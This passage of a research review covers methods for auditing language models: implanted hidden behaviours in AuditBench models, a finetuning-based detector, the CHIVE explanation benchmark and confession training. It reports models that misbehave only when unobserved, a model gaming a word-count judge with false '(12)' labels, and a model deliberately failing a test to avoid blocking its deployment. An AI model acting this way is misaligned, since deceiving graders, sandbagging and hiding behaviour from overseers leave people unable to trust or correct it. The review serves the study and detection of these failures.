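As with planted cues, evaluators have to verify that an implanted behaviour is present before blaming a tool for missing it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of the AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B. Before looking at the results, they registered two criteria:

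1. The model shows the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts that should trigger it.
2. Its rate exceeds that of the unaltered Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Only 7 of the 13 met both. The other six were supposed to flatter users, agree with users' mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, write exploitable scoring rules for other AI systems, or hide messages in training data.

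This doesn't show that the six behaviours are absent. A model could fail because its behaviour is too weak, because the unaltered model often does the same thing, or because the prompts were poor at triggering the behaviour. The check also covered only the Qwen models, while the success rates in the table above come from the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all the altered Llama models show their behaviour more often than the unaltered Llama, but that is a much weaker test than the two criteria. If an investigator misses a behaviour that a model barely has, the tool may not be the cause.

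Kane and colleagues needed this check because they were testing a new auditing tool. The tool trains a small part of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster. The tool distinguished all seven verified models from the unaltered Qwen3-14B.

The researchers also trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their responses, and paired each with a control trained to behave well in all cases. Ten standard ways of provoking misbehaviour produced it about equally often in both groups. After the researchers trained 5% of each model's parameters on examples of the misbehaviour, every flawed model showed it more strongly than its control.

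Unlike AuditBench, this design could measure false alarms, but five pairs are far too few to estimate their rate. Kane and colleagues state that they have not established the tool's error rates. The tool also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so, like a test for a known hospital tag, it can't find a flaw the auditor hasn't thought of.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, propose testing explanations on behaviour that arises naturally. Since nobody knows the cause beforehand, they look for it by experiment. Their system, CHIVE, works as follows:

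1. Give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second language model look for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. Have it edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses, and record how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have another model judge how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function adds `min` to a random number below `max`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the spurious cue of the input names instead of the arithmetic, although nobody had planted the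 names as a cue.

The experiments become test questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, answers with or without an explanation tool. The tool is useful if it improves the predictions.

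This design gives as much credit for identifying a silly cause as a sensible one. It also guards against tools that make every edit seem important, because each investigation supplies up to two edits that mattered and up to two that didn't. With equal numbers of each, such a tool would leave the predictor right only half the time. The edits that didn't matter are plausible edits that the investigating model had considered worth testing.

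Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, of a type that had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved the predictions for either of two target models, and changing the predictor or the tools' settings made no difference. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. One tool's outputs explicitly stated this causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

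They suggest that the same tools do better on implanted behaviours because the causes are easier to spot. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, that word shows up in its internal activity even though it isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the name `max`, and looks no more suspicious than the rest of the prompt.

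The result suggests that success in an auditing game may not carry over, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless. Anyone with access to the model can answer these questions by making the edit, so the test is only a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. The predictor also could not alter the model's internal activity, which rules out some of the more powerful tools. And the questions cover only behaviour whose cause a clean edit reveals, so like other removal tests they can miss a phrase's influence when another phrase is enough to trigger the behaviour.

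The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer. But a different model given the same training predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the improvement seems to come from learning how the model tends to behave rather than from special access to its own reasoning.

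### Rewarding a model for reporting its own faults

The designs so far score tools and investigators, but a developer can also reward the model itself for exposing its faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a "confession" after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

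Rewarding the answer and the explanation separately avoids a conflict in ordinary training. If one reward covers both, a model can get a higher reward by cheating and then describing its work as sound.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

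Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model would not simply learn to deceive the confession judge too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more reward. If a false denial also fools the confession judge 50% of the time, the model earns more reward by admitting the cheat as long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than 50% of the time. The judge usually should, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence.

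An experiment supports this. A model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words, and its judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the model admitted failure more and more often, eventually nearly 100% of the time.

The argument would be weaker for a model that could predict which denials the judge will accept. When the model admits a fault, the judge has to check only that fault, while checking a denial can be as hard as checking the whole answer. If denials succeeded 95% of the time and admissions 90%, the model would get more reward by lying.

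Confessions also cover only part of what an explanation should. They report whether the model followed its instructions, but a model can rely on a spurious cue without breaking any of them. Barak and colleagues tested whether confessions help a monitor detect the influence of hints and biases. In many cases, the monitor did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought. They acknowledge that a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but never mention others.

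A model can truthfully confess to what it did without revealing why. In one test, the model was told in its instructions that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Confession training appeared to make its reports worse on this test. When the researchers read the reports that seemed to fail, they found that in most of them the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold.
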